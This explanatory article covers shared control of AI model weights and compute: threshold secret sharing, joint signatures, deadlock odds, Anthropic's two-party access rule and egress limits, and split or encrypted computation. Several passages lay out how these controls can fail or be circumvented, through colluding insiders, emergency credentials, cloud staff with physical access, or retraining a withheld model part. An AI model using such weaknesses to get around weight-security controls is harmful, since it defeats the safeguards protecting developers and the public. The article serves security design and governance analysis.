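# Shared control of AI model weights and compute: multi-party authorisation, key-holder deadlock and custodians

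## How control is shared among key holders, and how it gets blocked

Under shared control of an AI model, no single person or organisation can use the model, or devote a large amount of computing power to it, unless others agree. The parties usually give their agreement with cryptographic keys. Suppose that a company encrypts its most capable model and gives keys to five holders: two of its own directors, an auditing firm, a university and a government institute. Decrypting the model requires any three of the five keys. A few years later, the auditing firm has gone bankrupt and wiped its computers, and the one professor who knew where the university kept its key has died. The institute still has its key but will not use it, because it thinks the model is dangerous. The two directors want to run the model but cannot, because they have only two keys between them.

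This is a deadlock, meaning that the required approval cannot be obtained and the scheme's ordinary rules offer no way forward. The example uses a *t-of-n threshold*, under which any t of the n key holders can act but fewer than t cannot. Here t is 3 and n is 5. A *blocking set* is a group of holders large enough to stop an action by not taking part. The smallest blocking set has n − t + 1 holders, which is three in this case. At the start, no two holders could have blocked the company. Once the firm and the university had dropped out, each of the other three holders, including the directors, had a veto.

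### Why anyone would divide control

The *weights* of a model are the numbers that make it up after training. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model on their own machines and by their own rules, so control over the weights determines who can use an existing model, and a thief needs to succeed only once. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) warns that more capable models could become more valuable targets, and that protection has to cover insiders as well as outsiders. A *compute budget* is the amount of computation a user may spend, for example on one training run, so control over it helps determine whether anyone trains the next model.

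The oldest reason for requiring a second signature is to guard against insiders. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) gives the example of a compromised bank employee who approves high-value transactions. An engineer with sole access to a model's weights is in much the same position. Some people also worry that a chief executive, a faction or a government office in control of the strongest available model could turn it against everyone else. Requiring outside signatures does not make such a seizure of power impossible, but it means more people would have to go along with it.

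Some parties want to build a model together but do not trust each other. Reuel and colleagues use the term "shared model governance" for arrangements in which all parties must agree before a model can be trained or run. Their examples are investors who pool money for one model but each have their own demands about its training, and state-backed institutes from several countries that work on joint research. They present this as an open research problem, so it is still a proposal. Because their definition requires unanimity, any single party can block the model from being trained or run.

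### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced the basic tool for dividing control of a key. A key kept in one well-guarded place is safe from thieves but can be destroyed by a single accident, and every extra copy gives thieves another place to look. Physical locks are impractical for sharing control among many people. In a textbook puzzle that Shamir cites, a cabinet that opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

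His solution uses the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line. In a small example, the secret is the number 5, and any two of three holders can recover it. The person who sets up the scheme, the dealer, picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Each holder receives one value, called a *share*. The first share is f(1) = 8. The second is f(2), which is 11 and leaves 0, and the third is f(3), which is 14 and leaves 3. The dealer then destroys the line.

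If the second holder loses his share, the other two can still recover the secret by combining their points, (1, 8) and (3, 3). From x = 1 to x = 3, the line changes by 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so it rises by 3 for each step in x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which is 8 − 3 = 5.

The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would fit a slope of 8, a secret of 1 would fit a slope of 7, and so on up to a secret of 10, which would fit a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share leaves all eleven as likely as they were before. More computing power does not help, because the share contains no information about the secret. Real systems use enormous primes instead of 11, so that guessing the secret is impractical too.

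For a 3-of-5 rule, the dealer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of t requires a curve of degree t − 1. Shamir recommended issuing 2t − 1 shares, which gives five shares for a threshold of three. If accidents destroy two of the five and thieves copy two of the remaining three, the owners can still recover the key but the thieves cannot.

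Applied to AI, the scheme has two limits. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, point out that in Shamir's method every share is as large as the secret itself. Splitting the weights directly would give each holder a file the size of the whole model, so the natural design encrypts the weights and splits only the short key. The more serious limit is that recovering the key puts it in one place, and the decrypted weights then sit on somebody's machine. Whoever controls that machine can copy the weights and never need the other holders' approval again. Unless something else confines the decrypted copy, such as specially protected hardware, the threshold controls only the first decryption.

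### Signing together

Much of what a group wants to control is the signing of payments, software updates or permissions to run. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing device requires three executives' magnetic cards. The device builds a temporary copy of the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Everyone has to trust the device while the copy exists. Two later techniques avoid making this copy.

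With *multisignatures*, each holder signs with their own complete key, and whoever checks the result confirms that enough of the right people have signed. With *threshold signatures*, the group has one public key, and the matching private key exists only as shares. Each holder computes a partial signature, and these combine into a single ordinary signature. Brandão and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, which signs a message, written as a number m, by raising it to a secret power d. In a simplified example without the modular arithmetic, suppose d is 7 and is split into 2, 4 and 1. The holders separately compute m², m⁴ and m¹, which multiply together to give m⁷, the correct signature. None of the holders has seen the 7, although the dealer who split it has.

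That version needs all three holders, so one who sends nothing stops the signing. A holder who sends a wrong number also stops it, because the product comes out wrong, and the others may not know who sent it. Other versions work with any threshold, and *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, June 2024) fully specifies one. Official standards are further off. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, January 2026) invited cryptographers to submit designs, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks on them over four days between 30 September and 13 October.

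The choice between multisignatures and threshold signatures matters once key holders disagree. A multisignature can show who signed, which *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) counts as a deterrent to misconduct. A threshold signature looks the same whichever holders took part, so outsiders cannot identify them. However, the same study notes that a group using threshold signatures can change its holders without a blockchain transaction. With multisignatures, everyone who checks the signatures has to accept a new list of keys.

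### Mathematical rules and software rules

A rule that three people must approve an action can be enforced by splitting the signing key into shares or by software that checks each request. IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes technical patterns for institutions, describes both methods in a custody pattern it last reviewed in April 2026. In its example, a bank issues a bond under a 2-of-3 rule across compliance, operations and treasury. No one, however senior, can produce a signature with fewer than two shares. A program called a "policy engine" enforces the bank's other rules, such as the limit on each transfer and the list of permitted recipients, by checking each request before passing it to the computers that hold the shares. IPTF warns that a compromised or badly configured engine can release signatures that violate the rules.

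An administrator who can edit the engine can therefore change the limit quickly, but cannot turn one share into two. However, the mathematics restricts the machines that hold shares, and it restricts people only to the extent that each of them controls a machine. In IPTF's example, the compliance desk approves on a dashboard, and the signing computers then sign. If one department ran all those computers and they signed whatever the dashboard passed on, the compliance desk's veto would be only a software setting. Multisignatures have a similar weak point. No one can forge an individual signature, but the rule requiring three of them is part of the program that checks them, so its strength depends on who can change that program.

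Software approval systems recover from deadlock more easily than schemes that split a key into shares. If two of three approvers disappear, an administrator can appoint new ones, but no administrator can restore a key when too many of its shares are lost. Any means of rescuing a blocked scheme also lets whoever controls it bypass a working one, so a designer has to decide whom, if anyone, to trust with that power.

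### What the key is for

The damage from a deadlock depends on what the missing keys would have done.

If a shared key is needed to decrypt the weights and too few holders remain to use it, the owner has to train the model again unless another copy exists. A copy that is already decrypted keeps running, so the loss of the key may go unnoticed until a machine restarts and needs it.

A key may *sign changes*, for instance to the rules that a chip enforces or to the list of key holders. A deadlock then blocks those changes. Existing functions keep working, so this is the mildest outcome in the short run, but it gets worse with time because nobody can fix flaws discovered later. If replacing a lost key holder also requires signatures, the remaining holders cannot end the deadlock by appointing a new one.

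A key may also *renew a licence*, meaning a signed, expiring permission that a chip checks before it computes at full speed. This too is a proposal for AI, since Reuel and colleagues list as a question for research licences that a chip verifies before it runs a model. A deadlock over renewal has no effect until the licence expires, when the machines stop. If a licence lasts thirty days and the holders deadlock on day ten, the user has twenty days left. A compute budget works the same way, except that it runs out through use.

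These differences determine who benefits from delay. Holders who like the present rules need only wait when the dispute is over changing them, but in a dispute over renewal, waiting helps whoever wants the machines to stop. An institute with one key can therefore be harmless in one scheme and very powerful in another with the same threshold.

### The odds of deadlock and of misuse

Requiring more key holders to approve a request makes it harder for an attacker to gain control, but easier for absent holders to block the request. To estimate the size of this tradeoff, suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when a request arrives and a 1% chance of being controlled by an attacker, all independently. These percentages are round numbers chosen for comparison, not measurements.

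| Rule | Missing holders that block | Chance of deadlock | Compromised holders that suffice for misuse | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 5% | 1 | 1% |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 14.3% | 3 | 0.0001% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.73% | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.001% |

The 3-of-3 deadlock figure is the chance that at least one of the three holders is missing, 1 − 0.95³. A 2-of-3 deadlock requires at least two to be missing, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³. The remaining entries are calculated the same way.

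In the table, 3-of-3 has the lowest chance of misuse, but it deadlocks almost three times as often as a single key. Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 cuts the chance of deadlock about twentyfold and raises the chance of misuse about three-hundredfold, though from a very small base. This trade-off is unavoidable when the number of holders is fixed. With n holders and a threshold of t, misuse takes t holders and blocking takes n − t + 1, so raising the threshold by one means that misuse takes one more holder and blocking takes one fewer. Adding holders can reduce both risks, which is why 3-of-5 has lower chances of misuse and deadlock than 2-of-3. It also gives an attacker more targets, and Brandão and colleagues caution against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security.

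The table describes a new scheme, before any keys are permanently lost. If two of the five holders lose their keys for good and nobody replaces them, the 3-of-5 rule in effect requires all three remaining holders, and the chance of deadlock rises from 0.12% to 14.3%. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) models schemes whose threshold changes over time. In one example, a scheme for three executives eventually accepts any one of their keys, so losing two does not lock up the money. With the percentages used here, a 1-of-3 rule would deadlock about 0.01% of the time but allow misuse about 3% of the time. The study also finds that the gradual loss of keys does not by itself justify a changing threshold.

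All these figures hold only if key holders fail independently, and real ones seldom do. Five employees of one company all lose their authority on the day a court appoints an administrator. Bodies in one country all receive the same government order, and computers running the same software have the same faults. If such an event has even a 1% chance of disabling all five holders at once, the chance of deadlock under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the common cause. The chance of misuse is even more sensitive. A software flaw with a one in a thousand chance of exposing all five shares makes misuse about a hundred times likelier than the table shows.

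The usual advice is to spread the holders out. IPTF recommends keeping the signing computers in separate operational domains, and Brandão and colleagues discuss varying the operating system and the vendor. This is sound advice for machines, but when the holders are people or governments, those with no employer, country or interest in common are also more likely to disagree. A single dispute can then make several keys unavailable at once, as when three rival governments side against two and all three withhold their keys. Spreading keys across rivals therefore protects against theft by any one of them but makes a political deadlock more likely, and the percentages in the table account for neither effect.

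### How holders come to block

Loss is the simplest cause of deadlock. The key no longer exists, so persuading or paying its holder cannot restore it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of key recovery in finance, treats threshold schemes as a remedy for lost shares only while enough other shares remain usable. Absence looks the same from outside, but the key still exists and its holder is ill, detained, under sanctions or cut off from the network. Absence often ends by itself, though a licence may expire first.

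When a key holder withdraws from the arrangement, the effect depends on what they do with their share. Shamir observed that a share is truly deleted only when the departing executive makes it inaccessible even to himself. A holder who leaves but keeps the share counts towards the blocking set while withholding it, and could later contribute it to a misuse. *SoK* lists stale fragments among the dangers of threshold recovery for this reason.

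A holder who stays may refuse to approve a particular request while the scheme keeps working for all others. Blocking rotation, the replacement of a key or the people who hold it, can do more harm. An outgoing holder may decline to hand over, or the others may fail to agree on a successor. Daily work continues, so no one notices the deadlock until the next time a key or holder is lost. Even resharing, which gives a new group fresh shares of the same secret, needs enough of the old holders to take part.

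A key holder who is willing to sign may first demand something in return. In a 3-of-5 scheme with all five keys available, this seldom works because the others can ask someone else to sign. If two keys are lost, all three remaining holders must sign, so each can demand a large share of the model's value. They may well fail to agree even though all three would gain from a deal, because each hopes another will give way. A bargaining holder can also claim to have lost their key or to object on principle, and the others may be unable to check.

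Some of this blocking is intentional. Shamir wrote that giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group", and offered a threshold as a way to let a large enough minority block an action. A refusal is a legitimate veto when the scheme gave the holder a say over that kind of decision and the holder uses it to decide the matter at hand. Blocking is a failure when nobody has decided anything, as when a key is lost, or when a holder uses a key to get something unrelated to its purpose, such as by withholding a routine renewal to win a concession elsewhere. How much blocking a scheme should tolerate depends on its use. Brandão and Peralta require every design to protect the secrecy of the key, but they accept designs in which a malicious party can halt the process, provided that availability is not critical to the application. That rule is sensible for a laboratory whose main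 fear is theft, but not for a hospital that depends on the model every day.

A veto and a failure look the same cryptographically, because in both cases a share does not arrive. To treat them differently, a scheme has to require holders to sign refusals as well as approvals, and set in advance how long a holder can be silent before being counted as absent. Some cases are difficult even then. In the opening example, the government institute has a real objection to the model, but the rule gave it only one vote in five and required three holders to stop the company. The company was stopped even though only the institute had objected, because another holder had gone bankrupt and a third had died.

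## Two-party approval for access to model weights inside AI companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already requires employees to get a colleague's approval before they open a model's weights. This is much simpler than the five-holder scheme in the opening example, because both people work for the same company and answer to the same managers. A deadlock is therefore easy to end, but the rule restrains staff far more than it restrains the people who run the company.

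### How a request works

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying the most advanced models, and compared it to a vault that opens only for two people with two keys. Under this design, nobody has standing access to these systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic was itself still introducing two-party control, but it wrote that major technology companies already used it widely to defend against insiders and the most advanced attackers.

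Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the rule in operation. The rule is part of ASL-3, a set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An employee who wants access to the weights logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second party must authorise the access at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a period the report does not state. Anthropic specified in its February 2026 risk report that the second party is another employee, and said it had removed some details of the rule for public safety.

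The physical key only verifies who is requesting access and is not a share of a split secret. Software enforces the two-party approval rule.

Approval on request is useful even when the colleague asks few questions. If an engineer had standing access, anyone who took over the engineer's account could copy the weights at any time. Under the two-party rule, the intruder also has to send a request that another person will see. Legitimate access leaves a record of the request, the reason and the approver, so access without that record is suspicious. Anthropic collects its security logs centrally, analyses them automatically, and says two-party control makes access to the weights easier to monitor.

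The servers that answer users' questions also load the weights, without anyone filing a request. An engineer who could change the software on those servers could make it copy the weights elsewhere, so companies have to review code changes as well as approve people's access. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's (2026) public log of safety policy changes contains a plan to combine the two so that no one keeps permanent, highly privileged access. By May 2025, the company required additional reviews for some code changes, cryptographic signatures on all changes in the sensitive repositories, and a designated team to own the critical parts.

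### Limits on outgoing data

Requiring a colleague's approval controls who can access the weights, but not what they do once they have access. To limit theft at that stage, Anthropic relies partly on restricting how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are stored. The February 2026 report describes the weights as several terabytes, so stealing them under this restriction would be slow.

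Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and that outbound traffic is limited to 10 megabytes per second. Both numbers are invented for illustration. Copying the whole model out would take about 56 hours. Anthropic also makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, so a thief who stole one session and could not log in again could copy at most 36 gigabytes, less than 2% of the model. A dishonest employee could log in again, but 56 hours of unusual traffic would give the security team a good chance to notice and cut it off.

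Limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights help when an attacker has fooled the approver or found a way in that needs no approval. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025 and expected to tighten them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult. In announcing its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic described these limits as more unusual than two-party authorisation, which it said other security-conscious organisations already used.

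### Whom the rule is meant to stop

Anthropic does not promise that the two-party rule will stop a dishonest engineer with access to the weights. Its ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate espionage teams and "basic" insiders, but not sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request time-limited access. Before the company amended the policy on 14 May 2025, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control.

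That definition covers everyone allowed to use the two-party procedure. Anthropic therefore claims protection against an outsider who has stolen one employee's account, and against an employee who isn't allowed to request access. It does not claim that requiring a second approval will stop a determined employee who is allowed to request access, though it may stop some. Two employees acting together would also satisfy the rule.

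A careless approver is a more ordinary problem. Anthropic's February 2026 report gives some evidence from a different approval step, in which employees check commands before its coding agent, Claude Code, runs them. The company found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because people stop looking closely when almost every command is harmless. Requests to access the weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but almost all of them will also be legitimate.

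Two-party approval is also missing from some standard advice. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, lists six controls for the weights of deployed models, including encryption, secure servers and role-based access. The fuller table behind the guide lists nineteen, adding backups, guards, network isolation and regular scans for flaws. None of the nineteen requires a second approver, so a company could adopt them all and still let one authorised engineer copy the weights alone.

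RAND's table includes regular backups of the weights in secure locations, which would also help in a deadlock. Each backup needs the same approval rule as the original.

### An approver who resigns, is away or refuses

Suppose an engineer needs the weights on a Friday night to investigate a fault, and is one of twenty employees who can approve one another's requests. If the usual approver has resigned, the company closes that person's account and gives someone else the role. If the usual approver is asleep, the engineer can ask any of the other eighteen. The request would be blocked only if all nineteen colleagues were absent or refused, and users would probably notice nothing in the meantime, because the servers already have copies of the weights.

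An engineer who is refused access to model weights can ask another approver. Unless the system shows that approver the earlier refusal, it may only delay the engineer briefly. A company can make refusals harder to get around by recording them and sending disputed requests to its security team. But if the head of security objects on principle, the chief executive can overrule or replace them.

Two-party approval works well for a company worried about theft, because a thief has to get past one more person and honest work is rarely delayed. It does much less to address the risk that the company's leaders might misuse a powerful model, since they appoint both the approvers and the people who maintain the approval software, and can remove anyone's veto. It still makes secret misuse harder, because the leaders would need several employees to go along with them, any of whom could object or alert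 outsiders.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes industry-wide recommendations for models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams. It says developers of such models will probably need controls or monitoring strong enough to stop any insider, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's rules on use. Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, with a target date of 1 January 2027 set in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). Such logs could expose a chief executive who misused a model, but they would not make the chief executive get anyone else's consent beforehand.

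### Emergency access

If the program that handles approval requests fails during an attack, the engineers who need to respond may be locked out. Organisations often prepare for this with *break-glass access*, named after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. A sealed credential lets someone skip the usual approval. Using it sets off an alert, and afterwards the security team replaces the credential and examines everything its user did.

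An emergency credential lets one person reach the weights without a second person's approval, which makes theft more likely. If an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any given key holder, as assumed earlier, an attacker who needs both a particular requester and a particular approver succeeds 0.01% of the time. If one further employee holds an emergency credential and can act alone, the figure rises to about 1%, a hundred times higher. The alert and the review limit the damage, but they come after the credential is used, and the review cannot recover weights that have already been copied out of the company. The limit on outgoing data therefore matters here too, because it gives staff time to respond to the alert.

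Requiring two people for emergency access as well, perhaps on-call staff from different teams, removes most of that extra risk but brings back the possibility that one of them can't be reached. Companies also have to monitor how often the emergency route is used, because staff who find the ordinary procedure slow will be tempted to treat routine delays as emergencies.

The 2025 ASL-3 report does not describe a break-glass procedure. It lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the steps Anthropic still had to take. That phrase covers the whole security programme, so it does not show that anyone could bypass two-party approval.

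### Staff at data-centre partners

Anthropic's approval system governs its own employees, but many copies of the weights run on machines belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic says these partners must have equivalent protections, including measures against insider threats and approval controls for model deployments. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued on the forum that this requirement could not be enough to keep Anthropic's promises.

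Habryka's argument starts from the policy's explicit promise to protect against corporate espionage teams. The cloud companies compete with Anthropic in AI and could have such teams. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, its team could physically reach the machines and alter the access logs, and Habryka believed a competent team with that access could extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. He thought a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%.

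Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that the scenario fell outside the policy, because "insiders" could include people at partner companies and the May 2025 amendment had excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the promise excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people under the broad reading, compared with 50 to 100 under the ordinary one. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access. He had understood the definition to mean authorised access to the weights themselves, and said he was not sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights".

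Another commenter replied that Amazon's Nitro servers give no Amazon employee, however senior, any way to access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps that undermined this claim. Habryka responded that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and pointed to Anthropic's own paper on the additional protections that data centres would need.

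Both engineering points can be true. Nitro's design is good evidence of protection against an administrator who tries to log in, but weaker evidence of protection against a team that takes a server apart with management's approval. Habryka has the better case on the policy's wording, since Anthropic's own representative could not explain it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer version, but the February 2026 risk report still defined sophisticated insiders by access to systems that process the weights. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its roadmap as it expanded its own facilities. Moving weights into its own buildings would make it less dependent on partners but bring more of its staff close to the machines.

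Cloud partners can block Anthropic's use of a model without stealing its weights, because they can switch off the servers it runs on. Anthropic would still have the weights, but it would need somewhere else to run them.

### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

Under the procedure Anthropic describes, no outside body holds a key or approves access to the weights. Since April 2026, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve its choice of reviewers. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, counts the trust, the board and two senior executives as "veto points" on big advances in capability. These are votes on company decisions, and no technical control would block access to the weights if management ignored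 one.

Reviewers can see a good deal without having the power to stop anything. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, drew on evidence that Anthropic had not published for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen of its questions.

The nearest candidates for an outside key holder are the evaluators Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic promises the evaluators deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. By 15 December, it intends to publish a proposal on how governments can support such access, including what the evaluators need to see, who pays them and how to protect their independence. The evaluators are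 observers as the roadmap describes them, because it mentions no power to withhold approval.

An observer inside the company can still raise an alarm early, and the prospect of an alarm may change how the company behaves. But to become key holders, the evaluators would need a veto that Anthropic's own administrators could not override, because Anthropic could remove them from an ordinary list of approvers. The company would then have to plan for an evaluator that refuses approval or goes out of business.

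### A model stopped by law

In June 2026, the US government held no key to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-access model, but used an export-control directive to take it out of service for about 18 days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, a report by Amazon had prompted the directive, and Fable 5 returned with new safeguards that the US government had approved. Amazon is also one of the companies that host Anthropic's models.

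The directive worked because Anthropic obeyed it. The company still had the weights and could physically have kept running them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, Anthropic's invitation-only model, but broader filters against misuse. Anthropic could therefore change the safeguards without training a new model. A legal order would not have stopped a thief with a copy of the weights, who would have no service to suspend and would not want to comply.

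The government also had to act to block, whereas a key holder can block by doing nothing. The government had a concern that Anthropic could address and the authority to let the model return.

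## Models that run only when several parties take part

The evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed could warn about a model, but the company could still run it without them. Under shared model governance, the model would not run unless the evaluators took part.

There are four main ways to try to make a model run only when several parties take part. The parties can each hold a different part of the model, compute on secret shares of the weights, compute on encrypted weights, or release a decryption key only to protected hardware. All four are still prototypes or proposals as ways of sharing control over a model.

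### Giving each party part of the model

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. To run the model, Alice puts the input through her layer and sends the results, called *activations*, to Bob, who completes the calculation. During training, Bob also compares the output with the correct answer, adjusts his layers, and sends Alice the corrections she needs to adjust hers. Neither sends the other any weights.

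This technique, *model splitting*, adds very little computation, but it makes every run depend on the connection between the parties. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer. If a round trip between Alice and Bob takes 50 milliseconds, a 100-token answer takes five seconds longer.

If Alice leaves, the model stops at once. However, Bob can replace her layer with random numbers and train the model until it works again. The easier this retraining is, the weaker Alice's veto is and the less the split protects against a thief who steals Bob's part.

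Martic and colleagues measured how much retraining a network needs to recover from losing one of its parts. They trained several networks, wiped one part of each, and retrained them with full access to the original data or training environment. Two image classifiers, ResNet50 and AlexNet, needed about 35% and 40% of their original training to recover fully. Partial recovery often took far less. ResNet50 regained 90% of the improvement from its first training with between 2% and 15% of the training it had originally needed to reach that level, depending on which part was missing.

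Programs that learn to play video games were generally harder to repair because they have to gather their experience again. One of them, Rainbow, needed about 70% of its original training to recover fully, but only 39% to 52% when the researchers had kept a record of the trained program's recent play. A departing party therefore has a stronger veto if it takes such records with it.

The number of missing weights was a poor guide to how much training it took to replace them. In another game-playing program, A3C, replacing a first layer of about 8,000 weights took two-thirds as much training as the original run, while replacing a later layer of 1.2 million took one-third. Parties who want equal vetoes therefore can't rely on dividing the weights equally.

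For a model that cost $1 billion to train, 40% would be $400 million. A departing party could impose that cost and months of delay, but could not block the model permanently. The cost may be lower, because the researchers tried only a few retraining methods and describe their results as upper bounds. They also note that an attacker might have old activations to work from. This matters a great deal for language models, because their first layer is usually a table with one row of numbers per token. If Alice held only this table and Bob knew the inputs, he could copy it row by row from what she sent him.

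The version of AlexNet in this study also had only about 26 million weights, whereas Llama-3-8B, a small language model by today's standards, has about 300 times as many. The researchers did not test what happens when half the model is missing, which is the relevant case if two equal partners fall out, or if several states each hold a part, as in the Intelsat for AGI proposal.

### Computing on secret shares

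*Secure multi-party computation* hides the whole model from everyone. The parties split every weight into shares that look random, and calculate with the shares without reassembling any weight. In the simplest version, the shares of a number add up to that number.

Suppose Alice and Bob want to multiply a weight of 7 by an input of 6, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so that 107 counts as 7. The weight is split into 30 for Alice and 77 for Bob, and the input into 85 for Alice and 21 for Bob. Adding two secret numbers is easy, because each party adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder, because (30 + 77) × (85 + 21) includes terms such as 30 × 21, which combine one of Alice's shares with one of Bob's.

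The usual solution is to prepare two random numbers and their product in advance. Cryptographers call these three numbers a *Beaver triple*. Alice and Bob receive only shares of them.

| Number | True value | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, w | 7 | 30 | 77 |
| Input, x | 6 | 85 | 21 |
| Random number, a | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Random number, b | 2 | 90 | 12 |
| Product, a × b | 8 | 61 | 47 |

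The multiplication then takes three steps:

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of w and announces the result. Alice gets −20, which counts as 80, and Bob gets 23. These add up to 103, so both now know that w − a = 3. Neither learns the weight, because neither knows a.
2. They do the same with x and b. Alice announces 95 and Bob announces 9, so x − b = 4.
3. Since w is a + 3 and x is b + 4, the product wx equals ab + 4a + 3b + 12. Alice works this out from her own shares: 61 + 200 + 270 + 12 = 543, which counts as 43. Bob leaves out the 12, which only one of them should add, and gets 47 + 216 + 36 = 299, which counts as 99.

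Their results, 43 and 99, add up to 142, which counts as 42, the product of 7 and 6. Each party still holds only a random-looking share of that answer until they choose to combine the shares.

A language model needs billions of these multiplications, and other operations that are slower to do on shares. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B between two parties with one graphics processor each. A single pass over 64 tokens took 10.6 seconds and used up 160 gigabytes of random material prepared in advance. A much smaller model, BERT-base, took 1.1 seconds in their tests. They projected that this would rise to 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one. In tests on small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the time from under a second to several seconds, even without network delays.

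The overhead of sharing control is probably higher than these figures suggest. Ma and colleagues aimed to hide users' prompts, and they treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise. If the weights were hidden, the parties would also need to use the procedure above wherever the model multiplies a weight by an input. The security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol, so it does not cover a party that deliberately sends wrong numbers.

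A party that leaves stops the calculation immediately, even in the middle of an answer. Its veto is much stronger than under model splitting, because Bob would be left with random-looking numbers instead of most of a working model that he could retrain. But if Alice accidentally loses her shares and has no backup, the model can't be recovered. Splitting everything by Shamir's method instead of simple addition would let any three of five parties complete a run, even if the other two had left or objected.

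Whoever prepares the random material can also block the model. Each Beaver triple can safely be used only once, because reusing one would reveal how the secrets differ. At 160 gigabytes a run, a stock for a thousand short runs would fill 160 terabytes. If an outside supplier stopped delivering, the parties could continue until the stock ran out, much as they could continue until a licence expired if someone refused to renew it. Alice and Bob can avoid depending on a supplier by generating the material together, but that takes more computation and communication.

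### Computing on encrypted weights

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. A toy version of RSA, the system used earlier to illustrate joint signing, encrypts a number by cubing it, so 7 becomes 343 and 6 becomes 216. A server that multiplies the two encrypted numbers gets 74,088, which is the cube of 42, so it has computed the encrypted product of 7 and 6 without decrypting either number. Anyone can reverse the toy version by taking a cube root, but real RSA works with remainders after division by a very large number, and only the holder of the private key can reverse that encryption.

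RSA can multiply encrypted numbers but cannot add them. *Fully homomorphic* schemes do both, which is enough to run a neural network if engineers replace its more complicated functions with close approximations.

To share control of a model in this way, the parties would create a public key whose private key exists only as shares. They would encrypt the weights under the public key and give them to a server, which would compute an encrypted answer. Each party would then partially decrypt the answer, and combining the results would make it readable. Reuel and colleagues describe a version in which decryption needs the private keys of all the parties, and list it as something for future researchers to demonstrate.

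The main obstacle is speed. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for the same task with a different implementation, and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. Without encryption, the task takes about 2 trillion arithmetic operations, which one H100 can do in roughly a hundredth of a second. Even TurboFHE is therefore thousands of times slower than running the model unencrypted. These times also cover only the prompt, and every token of the answer needs a further pass.

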